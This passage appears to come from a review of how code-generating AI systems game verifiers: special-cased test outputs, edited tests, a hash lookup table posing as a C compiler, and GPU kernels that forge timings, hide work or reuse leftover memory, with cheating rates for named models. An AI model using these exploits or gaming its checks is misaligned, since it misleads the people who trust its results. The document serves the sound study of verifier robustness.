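Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the larger Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-Gym. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives lowered reward on the affected tasks by 13 points but did not detectably change held-out scores. Because three-quarters of the known false positives still earned reward, this experiment compares the original tests with only slightly stricter ones. Removing or repairing the tasks whose tests reject correct fixes did raise scores, by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks.

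Deliberately planted errors have done more damage. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which a verifier consistently accepted certain wrong answers. Learning stalled below its potential or collapsed, depending on which wrong answers the verifier accepted, and the overall error rate did not predict which outcome occurred.

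## Building whole programs by search over visible tests

Resampling suits short exercises and single patches because each attempt can start from scratch. A search for a large program usually modifies its existing code and uses test results to decide which changes to keep. GenProg, whose evolved "repair" of a sorting program returned an empty list, modified real software this way years before language models could write code.

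### GenProg's 55 repairs

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in programs such as PHP, Python and gzip. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the published patches and found correct ones for only two of the defects.

Of the 414 patches that GenProg's developers published, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one input in the test suite they were supposed to pass. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and ignored its output. For PHP, the test script was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the patched copy of PHP. If a patch broke PHP so badly that the script crashed, GenProg counted a pass, because it discarded the part of the exit code that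 records a crash.

That left 110 patches that passed, of which 5 were correct. Of the 110, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making a function return early. In one libtiff defect, a check for integer overflow rejected input it should have allowed. The test suite had a test for that mistake but no test in which the check was needed, so the patches removed the check. This reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

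Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

They also gave GenProg better tests. They repaired the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. In the resampling ceiling, p/(p + q), the new tests reduced q, the chance of a wrong patch passing, to zero, but p, the chance of a correct patch passing, was already close to zero. A later repair system could express correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches.

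Test feedback contributed little to GenProg's results. For most defects, only one test failed at the start, so there was no intermediate score to guide evolution toward a fix. A rival tool that searched at random reportedly found patches faster. Coding agents based on language models program far better than GenProg and get much more informative feedback.

### Thirty programs with two test suites each

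SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, tests such agents on 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification, some starter code and a visible test suite that covers features one at a time. A held-out suite tests the same features in combination. In the SQL database task, for example, visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test might do all three in one query. Each task has a reference program that passes both suites, so a perfect score is possible.

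The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which ran several models. An outer loop around each agent chose which version of the program to continue from. The loop was either AIDE's tree search or one of two single-chain procedures, Linear (which returns the last version) and Autoresearch (which returns the best-scoring one).

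Visible scores came close to 100% in most settings, while held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three loops. Codex had its largest gap under Autoresearch and OpenCode had its largest under AIDE, so neither loop was consistently worse. Top-score selection can't be the whole cause, since Linear doesn't use it and had gaps too. But even under Linear, the agent gets the test results and revises its code to improve them.

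The gap grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task.

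Their explanation is that interactions between features multiply much faster than the features themselves. Ten features make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. The benchmark's design probably adds to the effect, because longer programs don't come with more visible tests. The shortest group of tasks has 53 visible tests on average and the longest has 54, although its programs are about nine times as long. A developer who wrote more tests for a bigger program might see a gentler slope.

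Longer searches did not close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step, and for Codex and Claude Code it increased late in the search. The 90th percentile stayed high and often rose. Some growth is expected, because a program that doesn't work at all fails both suites and has a gap of zero, but this explains early growth better than the late increases.

Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so the 26-point drop amounts to about three tests. Zhao and colleagues think the richer tests help when the agent is able to build a missing part but had no signal that it was missing. They suggest that the gap grew on the compiler because the extra tests imposed conflicting requirements on code whose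 parts depend heavily on one another.

### A lookup table in place of a compiler

The compiler task also produced the clearest case of a search discarding good work. A C compiler translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. Each of the 46 visible tests compiles a small program, runs it and checks its output against the right answer.

In one run, Codex wrote the code and AIDE chose among versions. One version in the search tree was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. For another version, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and recorded what each one printed in a table of 2,900 lines, indexed by a hash (a short fingerprint) of each program's text. Given a program to compile, this "compiler" computed the hash, looked up the stored output and emitted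 code that printed it.

This version passed 97% of the visible tests but failed every held-out test, because the table contained none of the held-out programs. AIDE ranked it above the genuine compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests on Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, outside SpecBench.

| Compiler | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) |
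|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine compiler from the AIDE run | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table from the AIDE run | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 186,000 | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

On the visible tests, a table of stored answers scores nearly the same as a large working compiler and far higher than the smaller genuine compiler.

Claude's C Compiler accepts many programs that it should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice in the same scope, because its developers built it against the GCC torture suite, which contains only valid C. It correctly compiles the suite's more than 900 programs, but nearly all of its roughly 50 held-out failures are invalid programs that it accepts. Its held-out score is also somewhat inflated, because half of the held-out tests come from that same suite.

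### How feedback changes the odds

When resampling from a fixed model, the chance q of drawing a wrong program that passes the visible tests is the same on every draw. Feedback changes the distribution the next program is drawn from, so q can rise during the search.

Suppose a program must pass ten tests, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of containing a trick that gets past any given test. A single independent attempt has a one-in-ten-billion chance (0.1¹⁰) of getting past all ten by tricks. A search that keeps each trick it finds and then works on the next failing test needs about ten attempts per test, or about 100 in total.

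Genuine improvements accumulate in the same way, which is why feedback is useful. Feedback raises p as well as q, and whether the returned program becomes more or less trustworthy depends on which rises faster. In a large program, the trick often has an advantage. A special case for one failing test may take three lines, while the proper repair may mean rebuilding a component that other features use. Rebuilding it can break tests that used to pass and lower the score for several steps, so a loop that always continues from the highest-scoring version will tend to abandon the rebuild.

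Many searches also show the model earlier code and its test results when asking for the next version. Vaid (2026) measured the effect of this kind of exposure in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code fails, and the instructions forbade writing code to get past that test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule 7% of the time when working alone. It did so 94% of the time when it could see a record in which a teammate's cheat was labelled as accepted, and 4% of the time when the record held only honest work.

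Labelling the cheat as rejected did not reliably prevent copying. In an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These were teams of agents, not steps in a search, but an evolutionary search supplies a similar record of earlier code and verdicts. The danger therefore depends a good deal on which model writes the code.

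### How much of the gap is inability?

One could object that SpecBench mostly measures how badly agents write large programs. Zhao and colleagues inspected the results and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. A fault they call feature isolation was much more common. In the SQL task, agents often wrote separate code for each kind of command, with no shared record of which columns existed. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this isn't deliberate reward hacking, though they call Δ the "reward hacking gap". Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps, as one would expect if the gap came from lack of skill.

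The experiment with richer tests is the paper's best reply to the objection that the agents lacked the ability to do the tasks. Showing the agents tests of combined features helped on the database task, which it would not have done if they couldn't build a database whose features worked together. On the compiler, and on the tasks where nothing changed, inability remains the likelier explanation. So the objection holds for some tasks but not others, and the published results don't show how much of the average gap comes from each group.

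The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust a program that passes. A database with isolated features that passes the whole visible suite is a false positive whether or not the agent could have done better. The cause does matter for judging the search. The SQL agents may have built the best database they could, even though the score overstated its quality. In the compiler run, the selection rule discarded a better program that the search had already produced.

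Data on deliberate exploits give mixed support to the hope that the problem will disappear as models get stronger. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed exploit rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

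In many of these exploits, the agent read the official solution in the project's version history, a shortcut unlike any in SpecBench. The runs also differed in what the agents could access, so the comparison is rough. Still, the exploit rate rose across several generations of improving models and then fell sharply, and general ability can't explain both changes.

### Tests that contradict the specification

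Inability is easier to rule out as an explanation when no correct program can pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two coding benchmarks and alters the tests so that they contradict the written description. A "one-off" task changes one expected answer, while a "conflicting" task adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agent's instructions are to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as cheating.

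If the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers but a test requires it to return False for 7, an agent can pass by adding a special case for 7. Conflicting tests are harder to pass because the same input must give two different answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed one such pair with code that counted how often it had been called and changed its answer on the second call.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and on 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased their output, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. Agents were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task when the original was easy, which is hard to reconcile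 with the idea that they cheat because the programming is too difficult for them.

The published SWE-bench rates could be too high or too low because some of the altered test files were broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later paper that reuses the benchmark, excludes 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. Some of the files wouldn't compile. An agent that repaired a broken file and passed would be counted as cheating, and an agent willing to special-case its output might have no way to pass.

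Zhong and colleagues also let agents resubmit after seeing which tests failed. This raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%.

Instructions made a much larger difference. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% when told to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The strict prompt helped less with o3, which still cheated 33% of the time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting models hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. An ordinary search has no such option, because a candidate that reports a faulty test fails. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents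 could still special-case them.

Newer models vary just as much. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran Anthropic's 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench tasks in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, so cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model strength. Every pass came from a special case in the solution, and none of the models passed a conflicting task.

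The agent often didn't need test results to write special cases. Of the 55 special cases that Ghosh traced, 16 were in the agent's first version of the program, before it had run any tests. The agent could read the expected answers in the test file. Giving agents fewer chances to resubmit would not have prevented these 16 cases.

One added sentence can also greatly increase the rate of cheating. When Vaid told single agents running GPT-5.6 Luna that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that did not get the sentence. The sentence accurately describes how most searches over tests work.

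A low cheating rate per attempt also gives limited protection when a search makes many attempts. On an impossible task p is zero, so any program the search returns is wrong. Opus 5.5 cheated on 5 of 90 one-off tasks, or 5.6%. If each attempt at any such task independently carried that risk, 50 attempts would produce at least one special-cased pass 94% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the cheats are likely to cluster on certain tasks. Faulty tests are common enough outside experiments for this to matter, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in SWE-Gym.

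## Writing fast GPU code against a timer

A test suite for a compiler or a database checks only whether the output is right. When the aim is fast code, the evaluator also times the program, and the search keeps the fastest one that passes. Many of these searches are for kernels that run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. A GPU kernel is a small program that does one job, such as multiplying two matrices, by running thousands of calculations in parallel. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run, and few programmers know how to write them.

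### Right first, then fast

KernelBench, a collection of 250 such tasks from Stanford University, is the usual benchmark. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The evaluator gives the reference and the candidate the same random inputs and compares their outputs. Because computers round fractions, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, so the evaluator accepts any output within a set tolerance. It then times the candidate and calculates the speedup, which is the reference's time divided by the candidate's.

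Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels. An incorrect kernel scored zero, and a correct one scored

S = 0.3 + reference time / candidate time.

A kernel with a real speedup of 1.1 scores 1.4, while one that makes the evaluator record a false speedup of 50 scores 50.3. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a score that levels off as the speedup grows. With its default settings, a speedup of 2 scores about 0.77 and a speedup of 100 scores 1.0. This limits how much a false speedup can distort training, but a search that keeps the top scorer would still choose a false speedup of 100 over a real speedup of 2.

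A timer takes a physical measurement while the candidate's code is running, whereas a test suite compares finished output with an answer. The candidate can therefore affect the timer's reading in ways unrelated to how fast it calculates.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary search in which language models write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported speedups of up to 381x on one operation and 147x on another, with a median of 1.34x across 250 tasks. They also released about 30,000 of the kernels as a "verified" dataset.

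Sakana AI soon withdrew part of this. In a statement that Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company admitted that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The search had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluator and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real gains would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The original median was already in that range, since a median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest values are.

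That September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. A new version of the search got an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49x when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some of the cheating kernels had apparent speedups of 50x to 120x.

The new search shows the models up to five earlier kernels that passed, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel with a false speedup that gets past the evaluator therefore appears at the end of the list, as the example to improve on. Vaid's experiments with teams of agents suggest that some models would copy it.

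Some of the loopholes were in the tasks themselves. METR's quality filters removed 43 tasks, according to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. One kind of task was to compute the average of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive fractions adding up to 1. The average of n such fractions is always 1/n, so a kernel can ignore its input and return a constant. That kernel is correct for every input, and its speed is real. The fault is a specification gap, because the task's writer wanted to test two operations but specified a constant.

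KernelBench also tests each kernel on only one input size. When Lange and colleagues timed their kernels on other sizes, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while the kernel for a more complex one kept it. The measured speedup covered only part of what a user would want from the kernel, even though no exploit was involved.

The published archive still needs filtering. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with Sakana AI's on 59 problems. For each problem, it uses the fastest archived kernel marked correct, skipping any that gamed the evaluator or merely called PyTorch.

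### An answer left in memory

Sakana AI doesn't explain in its statement how the memory exploit worked, but Baronio and colleagues describe a bug in KernelBench that would have the same effect. The evaluator ran the reference program immediately before the candidate. When the candidate then allocated GPU memory for its output, it could receive the block that the reference had just used. GPU memory isn't wiped between uses, so the block already contained the right answers. A kernel that calculated half of the output and left the rest of the block untouched would pass.

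A kernel can do this by accident. If a programmer forgot to process the last part of a matrix, a sound evaluator would reject the result. Here the mistake passes, and the kernel runs faster because it does less work. The fastest possible kernel does nothing, which the Stanford lab lists among the common exploits. A search that keeps the fastest passing kernel will therefore choose a broken kernel over a complete one, even if the bug was unintentional.

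This implementation gap is simple to fix. Baronio and colleagues ran the candidate before the reference, so the reference's answer wasn't yet in memory for the candidate to reuse. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes another fix, which keeps the reference's output in memory until the comparison is over so that the system can't reassign that memory to the candidate.

But related failures continued. In January 2026, the company Wafer reported in its *Case Study* that an agent's kernel showed an apparent 104.89x speedup while reading meaningless data from memory. The kernel passed every check until Wafer added one for determinism, which tests whether the same input always gives the same output.

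Fixing the memory bug also did not address kernels that avoided the task. In early experiments by Baronio and colleagues, a small model copied the PyTorch reference, or wrote a broken kernel with an instruction to fall back on PyTorch if it failed. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, wrote its own code for the trivial steps and left the expensive one to PyTorch. The outputs were right and the timer was accurate, but the researchers wanted new kernels and the evaluator checked only correctness and speed. They closed this specification gap by giving a score of zero to any response that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations.

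Tehrani and colleagues required the program to call a custom kernel when it ran. But a program can satisfy this rule by letting PyTorch do the calculation and then using a custom kernel to copy the result. They added GPT-5 as a judge to catch such cases, so their evaluator no longer relies on fixed rules alone.

### What 589 rejected submissions did

The most detailed count of these exploits comes from NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which collected 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models. Teams of agents worked on the problems in rounds, and each round could build on the correct kernels from the round before. The evaluator checked each kernel on several sets of random inputs, then timed it in three trials of 50 runs.

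Runtime checks and a language-model judge flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Four exploits account for 560 of them.

| Exploit | Flagged submissions | What the candidate does | Where the check fails |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Lowered precision | 259 (6.4%) | Calculates with less exact numbers, then converts the result to the required format | Specification or coverage gap |
| Altered timing functions | 134 (3.3%) | Replaces the function that reports the elapsed time | Implementation gap |
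| Work hidden from the timer | 100 (2.5%) | Does the calculation in a queue that the timer doesn't record | Implementation gap |
| Replayed output | 67 (1.6%) | Calculates the answer once, stores it and returns it in the timed runs | Coverage gap |

Altering a timing function is like overwriting the comparison function in a unit test. Kernels can also hide work from the timer, because a GPU can process several queues of instructions at once and the timer measures only one. Lin and colleagues responded by forbidding extra queues, which can put some kernels with legitimate uses for them at a disadvantage.

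A kernel that replays stored output resembles the compiler in SpecBench that looked up its answers. The stored answer is correct and the timer is accurate, but the timing loop repeats one problem, whereas a real user would send new data each time. Some kernels detected the repeated input by its memory address, so the evaluator now moves the data to a new address before every run.

Some of these apparent exploits could be honest errors. In one submission, the agent used a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them later. The first pass did the calculation and filled in the right answer, but the recording missed the calculation because one library had sent the work to a different queue. The timed replays therefore did nothing. Lin and colleagues call this kind of exploit particularly sophisticated, but a programmer could produce the same result by forgetting to tell the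 library which queue to use.

The 14.5% includes only what the checks and the judge caught. Counting undetected exploits would raise the figure, and removing mistaken flags would lower it. Some submissions contained compiled machine code disguised as text, which a judge reading the source code can't interpret. Because new exploits occasionally appear, a person also reviews every kernel that Lin and colleagues consider as a new standard for the benchmark.

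### Is lower precision cheating?

Computers usually store fractions in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, or in 16 bits, which gives about three in the common format FP16. Calculating in 16 bits is often much faster. A kernel can do the whole calculation in 16 bits and convert the result to 32 bits, so its output has the required format.

The case for allowing lower precision is that the evaluator's designers chose the tolerance. If they accept an error of 0.001, a kernel with an error of 0.0005 meets their requirement. AI developers also use lower precision deliberately, because many models work just as well with it. Lin and colleagues accept this argument in part, allowing lower precision within a calculation if the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance.

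But tolerances differ a great deal. Rounding a number near 1 to FP16 can change it by about 0.0005. A kernel with that error would pass under the tolerance of 0.001 that Tehrani and colleagues used, but fail under the 0.00001 that Lange and colleagues used for KernelBench. In some of the KernelBench tasks that METR removed, the correct outputs were around 0.01 or smaller, so a loose enough tolerance would accept a kernel that returned only zeros.

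A tolerance also applies only to the inputs tested. FP16 can't hold finite numbers above 65,504, so a kernel that uses it may be accurate on small random inputs but return infinity on larger ones. Small errors can also build up when one kernel's output feeds into the next. If the task requires 32-bit accuracy on all inputs, the tests have a coverage gap. If the tolerance is the only statement of how accurate the kernel must be, the gap is in the specification, and the designers can't fairly blame the candidate for errors they allowed.

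Even then, the speedup may be misleading. Part of a 16-bit kernel's speedup over a 32-bit reference comes from the lower precision, and a user who would accept 16-bit accuracy could run the reference in 16 bits too. Calling lower precision legitimate therefore requires a new baseline as well as a looser rule. Even if all 259 cases of lowered precision were allowed, most of the submissions that Lin and colleagues flagged would remain flagged (330, or about 8% of all submissions).

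*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the lost accuracy matters. It puts each new kernel into the software it was meant for, runs a complete AI model, and measures the model's accuracy and the total time. Across 31 tasks, the kernels preserved accuracy in 47.65% of cases and did not make the whole system faster on average.

Huang and colleagues argue that total running time is harder to fake than the time of one kernel. But the missing speedup doesn't prove that gains on other benchmarks were false. If a kernel takes up 5% of a system's running time, doubling its speed saves only 2.5% of the total. Measuring the whole system gives a more relevant number but a weaker signal for a search.

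### Competitions with public evaluation code

KernelBot hosts open competitions in which people and their coding agents try to write the fastest kernel. Anyone can read its evaluation code. Keeping that code secret might help, but agents may look for what evaluators hide. According to METR, OpenAI agents sought information in July 2026 on how an evaluation scored them.

Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, a paper for ICML 2026, found submissions that manipulated the timer and others with physically impossible scores. Their defence, KernelGuard, combines expert-written rules, a check against hardware limits and a language-model judge that looks for new tricks. The judge's high-confidence findings become fixed rules, which take little compute to run and are easy to inspect.

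The hardware check relies on a physical limit, which most programmatic verifiers lack. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on NVIDIA's H100 chip. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so no complete calculation can take less than about 0.138 milliseconds. Any faster time must be false, whatever exploit produced it. But the check would miss an exploit that made a 0.3-millisecond kernel appear to take 0.15 milliseconds.

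False speedups can be that modest. GPU MODE (2026), a community that runs kernel competitions, analysed an agent's entry to a competition whose evaluator timed 15 calls together and divided by 15. The entry did the work of all 15 calls in a single batch, which avoided most of the fixed overhead of starting a kernel. On one problem, the batch took 72.5 microseconds, so the evaluator recorded 4.8 per call, compared with 18.75 for a call on its own. The timer was accurate and the GPU did all the work, but the organisers wanted the time for one call, and someone who needs one answer at a time would gain nothing. The agent's code turned batching off for larger problems, where it didn't help.

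In three competitions for AMD chips, hacks fell from 3.45% of submissions (4,889 of 141,800) before KernelGuard was introduced to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards. This was not a controlled experiment, so changes in the participants or their agents may explain some of the fall. The counts also leave out hacks that nobody has recognised, and the Stanford lab warns that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect.

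A single undetected hack can still take first place, and the Stanford lab recommends that people inspect high-scoring kernels even after they pass every automatic check.

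## Checking only the final answer in mathematics and puzzles

A GPU kernel can interfere with the timer that measures it, but the check used by most mathematics benchmarks is much harder to interfere with. The model works through a problem in ordinary text and marks its final answer, usually with a box. A program extracts that answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a stored answer, ignoring everything the model wrote before it.

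The check works only if someone already knows the answer. Developers can use it to score models on a benchmark, to reward them during training, or to pick worked solutions for other models to learn from. It can't guide a search on an open problem, because the answer isn't known. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also points out that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement rather than a single answer. In some of the exceptions, such as the search for a counterexample, a program can test the proposed object directly, without a known answer.

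### How far to trust the comparison

Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the final answers that rule-based checkers accept in mathematics are correct. The same checkers reject 7 to 14% of correct answers on average, often because of formatting or notation. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these rejections by rewriting stored answers without changing their value, for example by adding a full stop. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

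Xin also tried answers that were wrong by exactly one. Three of the checkers rejected them all. The fourth rejected them when the stored answer was below 10,000 but accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more, because it allows an error of one part in 10,000. That tolerance suits measurements but not counting problems, where being off by one is a common mistake.

### Lucky answers

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition often used as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A blind guess therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, the same as the chance of drawing the overrated answer in the earlier example of top-score selection. The chance of at least one correct answer in n independent guesses is again 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% for 1,000 guesses. On a 30-question test, blind guessing would average 0.03 correct answers with one attempt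 per question, and 19 with 1,000 attempts per question if a single correct attempt earned credit.

Researchers give credit this way when they use coverage, or pass@n, to estimate which problems a model can solve. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of n attempts is correct. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue that coverage on problems with numerical answers increasingly reflects chance as n grows. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 100% coverage on one set of probability problems with 8,192 attempts, but the test set contained only 30 different answers. Picking at random from those 30 would give a 97% chance of hitting the right one within 100 attempts.

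The size of this effect matters in a dispute about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models were right more often on a single attempt, but that the original models solved more problems at least once when both had many attempts. They concluded that training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. That conclusion would fail if the original models caught up by luck.

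Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the solutions to problems that the original model rarely got right. The model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. Many of the rare correct answers were therefore real solutions, though the AIME sample is very small. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different result by counting an attempt only if the final answer is correct and a language-model judge approves the reasoning. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on AIME 2024 and 2025 even with 1,024 attempts. Which result is right depends partly on how well the judge recognises a valid derivation.

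The success rate of blind guessing also understates the problem, because a language model can guess much better than chance. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a small Qwen model give answers without any working. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 33 to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 different blind guesses would cover only 6.4% of the possible answers. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen some of the answers in its training data, but their evidence is indirect.

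Benchmark designers can make lucky guesses rarer by choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, requires "guessproofness". If a blind guess is right once in a billion tries, a million attempts give only a 0.1% chance of a correct answer. Choosing hard-to-guess answers doesn't protect against answers the model remembers. Mang and colleagues found similar rates of correct guesses on OlympiadBench, where many answers are formulas or functions.

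Researchers can also change what they count. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's attempts are correct. A blind guesser on AIME would score close to zero at any τ well above 0.001, however many attempts it had. They also prove that coverage is a weighted average of this measure:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ.

With k = 1,000 attempts, over 99% of the weight falls on success rates below 0.5%, so coverage at that scale barely measures reliability. On five kinds of unfamiliar problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% at τ = 0.2 but only 1.1% at τ = 0.8. The best of the trained versions fell by a much smaller proportion, from 33.6% to 23.3%.

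### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through a derivation that doesn't support it. For their EMNLP paper *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions step by step to find such cases. The solutions came from general-purpose Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The problems came from MATH, three years of AIME and the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH.

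Wang and colleagues call a solution a false positive if it reaches the right answer but skips essential steps, breaks the rules of logic, miscalculates or misunderstands a concept. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B listed the steps for solving an AIME problem, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, without carrying them out. It then gave the correct answer, 245.

In another case, the problem was to find the last digit of a power tower of 24 copies of 24. Qwen2.5-Math-7B misread the definition and used a much shorter tower, but 24 raised to any even power ends in 6, so the answer was the same. The annotators could ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer, but this misreading counted as an error. The false positive rate therefore depends on how strict the annotators are.

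Wang and colleagues took up to 256 samples per problem from the models and tried four ways of using them, including best-of-n and tree search. Taking more samples generally raised both the share of problems with a correct answer and the share with a correct answer and sound reasoning, but the gap between the two remained. False positives, or correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, were more common in coverage than in best-of-n, so perfect selection among the samples would gain less than coverage suggests. They were also more common on harder problems. The general-purpose models had a higher false-positive rate on AIME than the mathematical ones, and even the smallest Qwen model had a lower rate than Llama 70B.

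If p is the chance that an attempt reaches the right answer by a sound derivation, and q the chance that it does so by a flawed one, the ceiling on resampling is p/(p + q). This helps explain the effect of difficulty. On harder problems p falls, and unless q falls proportionally as fast, a larger share of the correct answers comes from flawed derivations.

Mang and colleagues found a larger divergence in a model they trained with an answer check. On AIME 2024, its ordinary coverage kept rising with more attempts, but coverage that also required sound reasoning levelled off at around 64 attempts and was only 26.7% at 1,024. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the reasoning, and its judgments agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of human experts.

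Stronger models make these errors less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which their model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 4 had flawed derivations, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical, because the problems were chosen for having produced flawed reasoning, and current models are stronger still.

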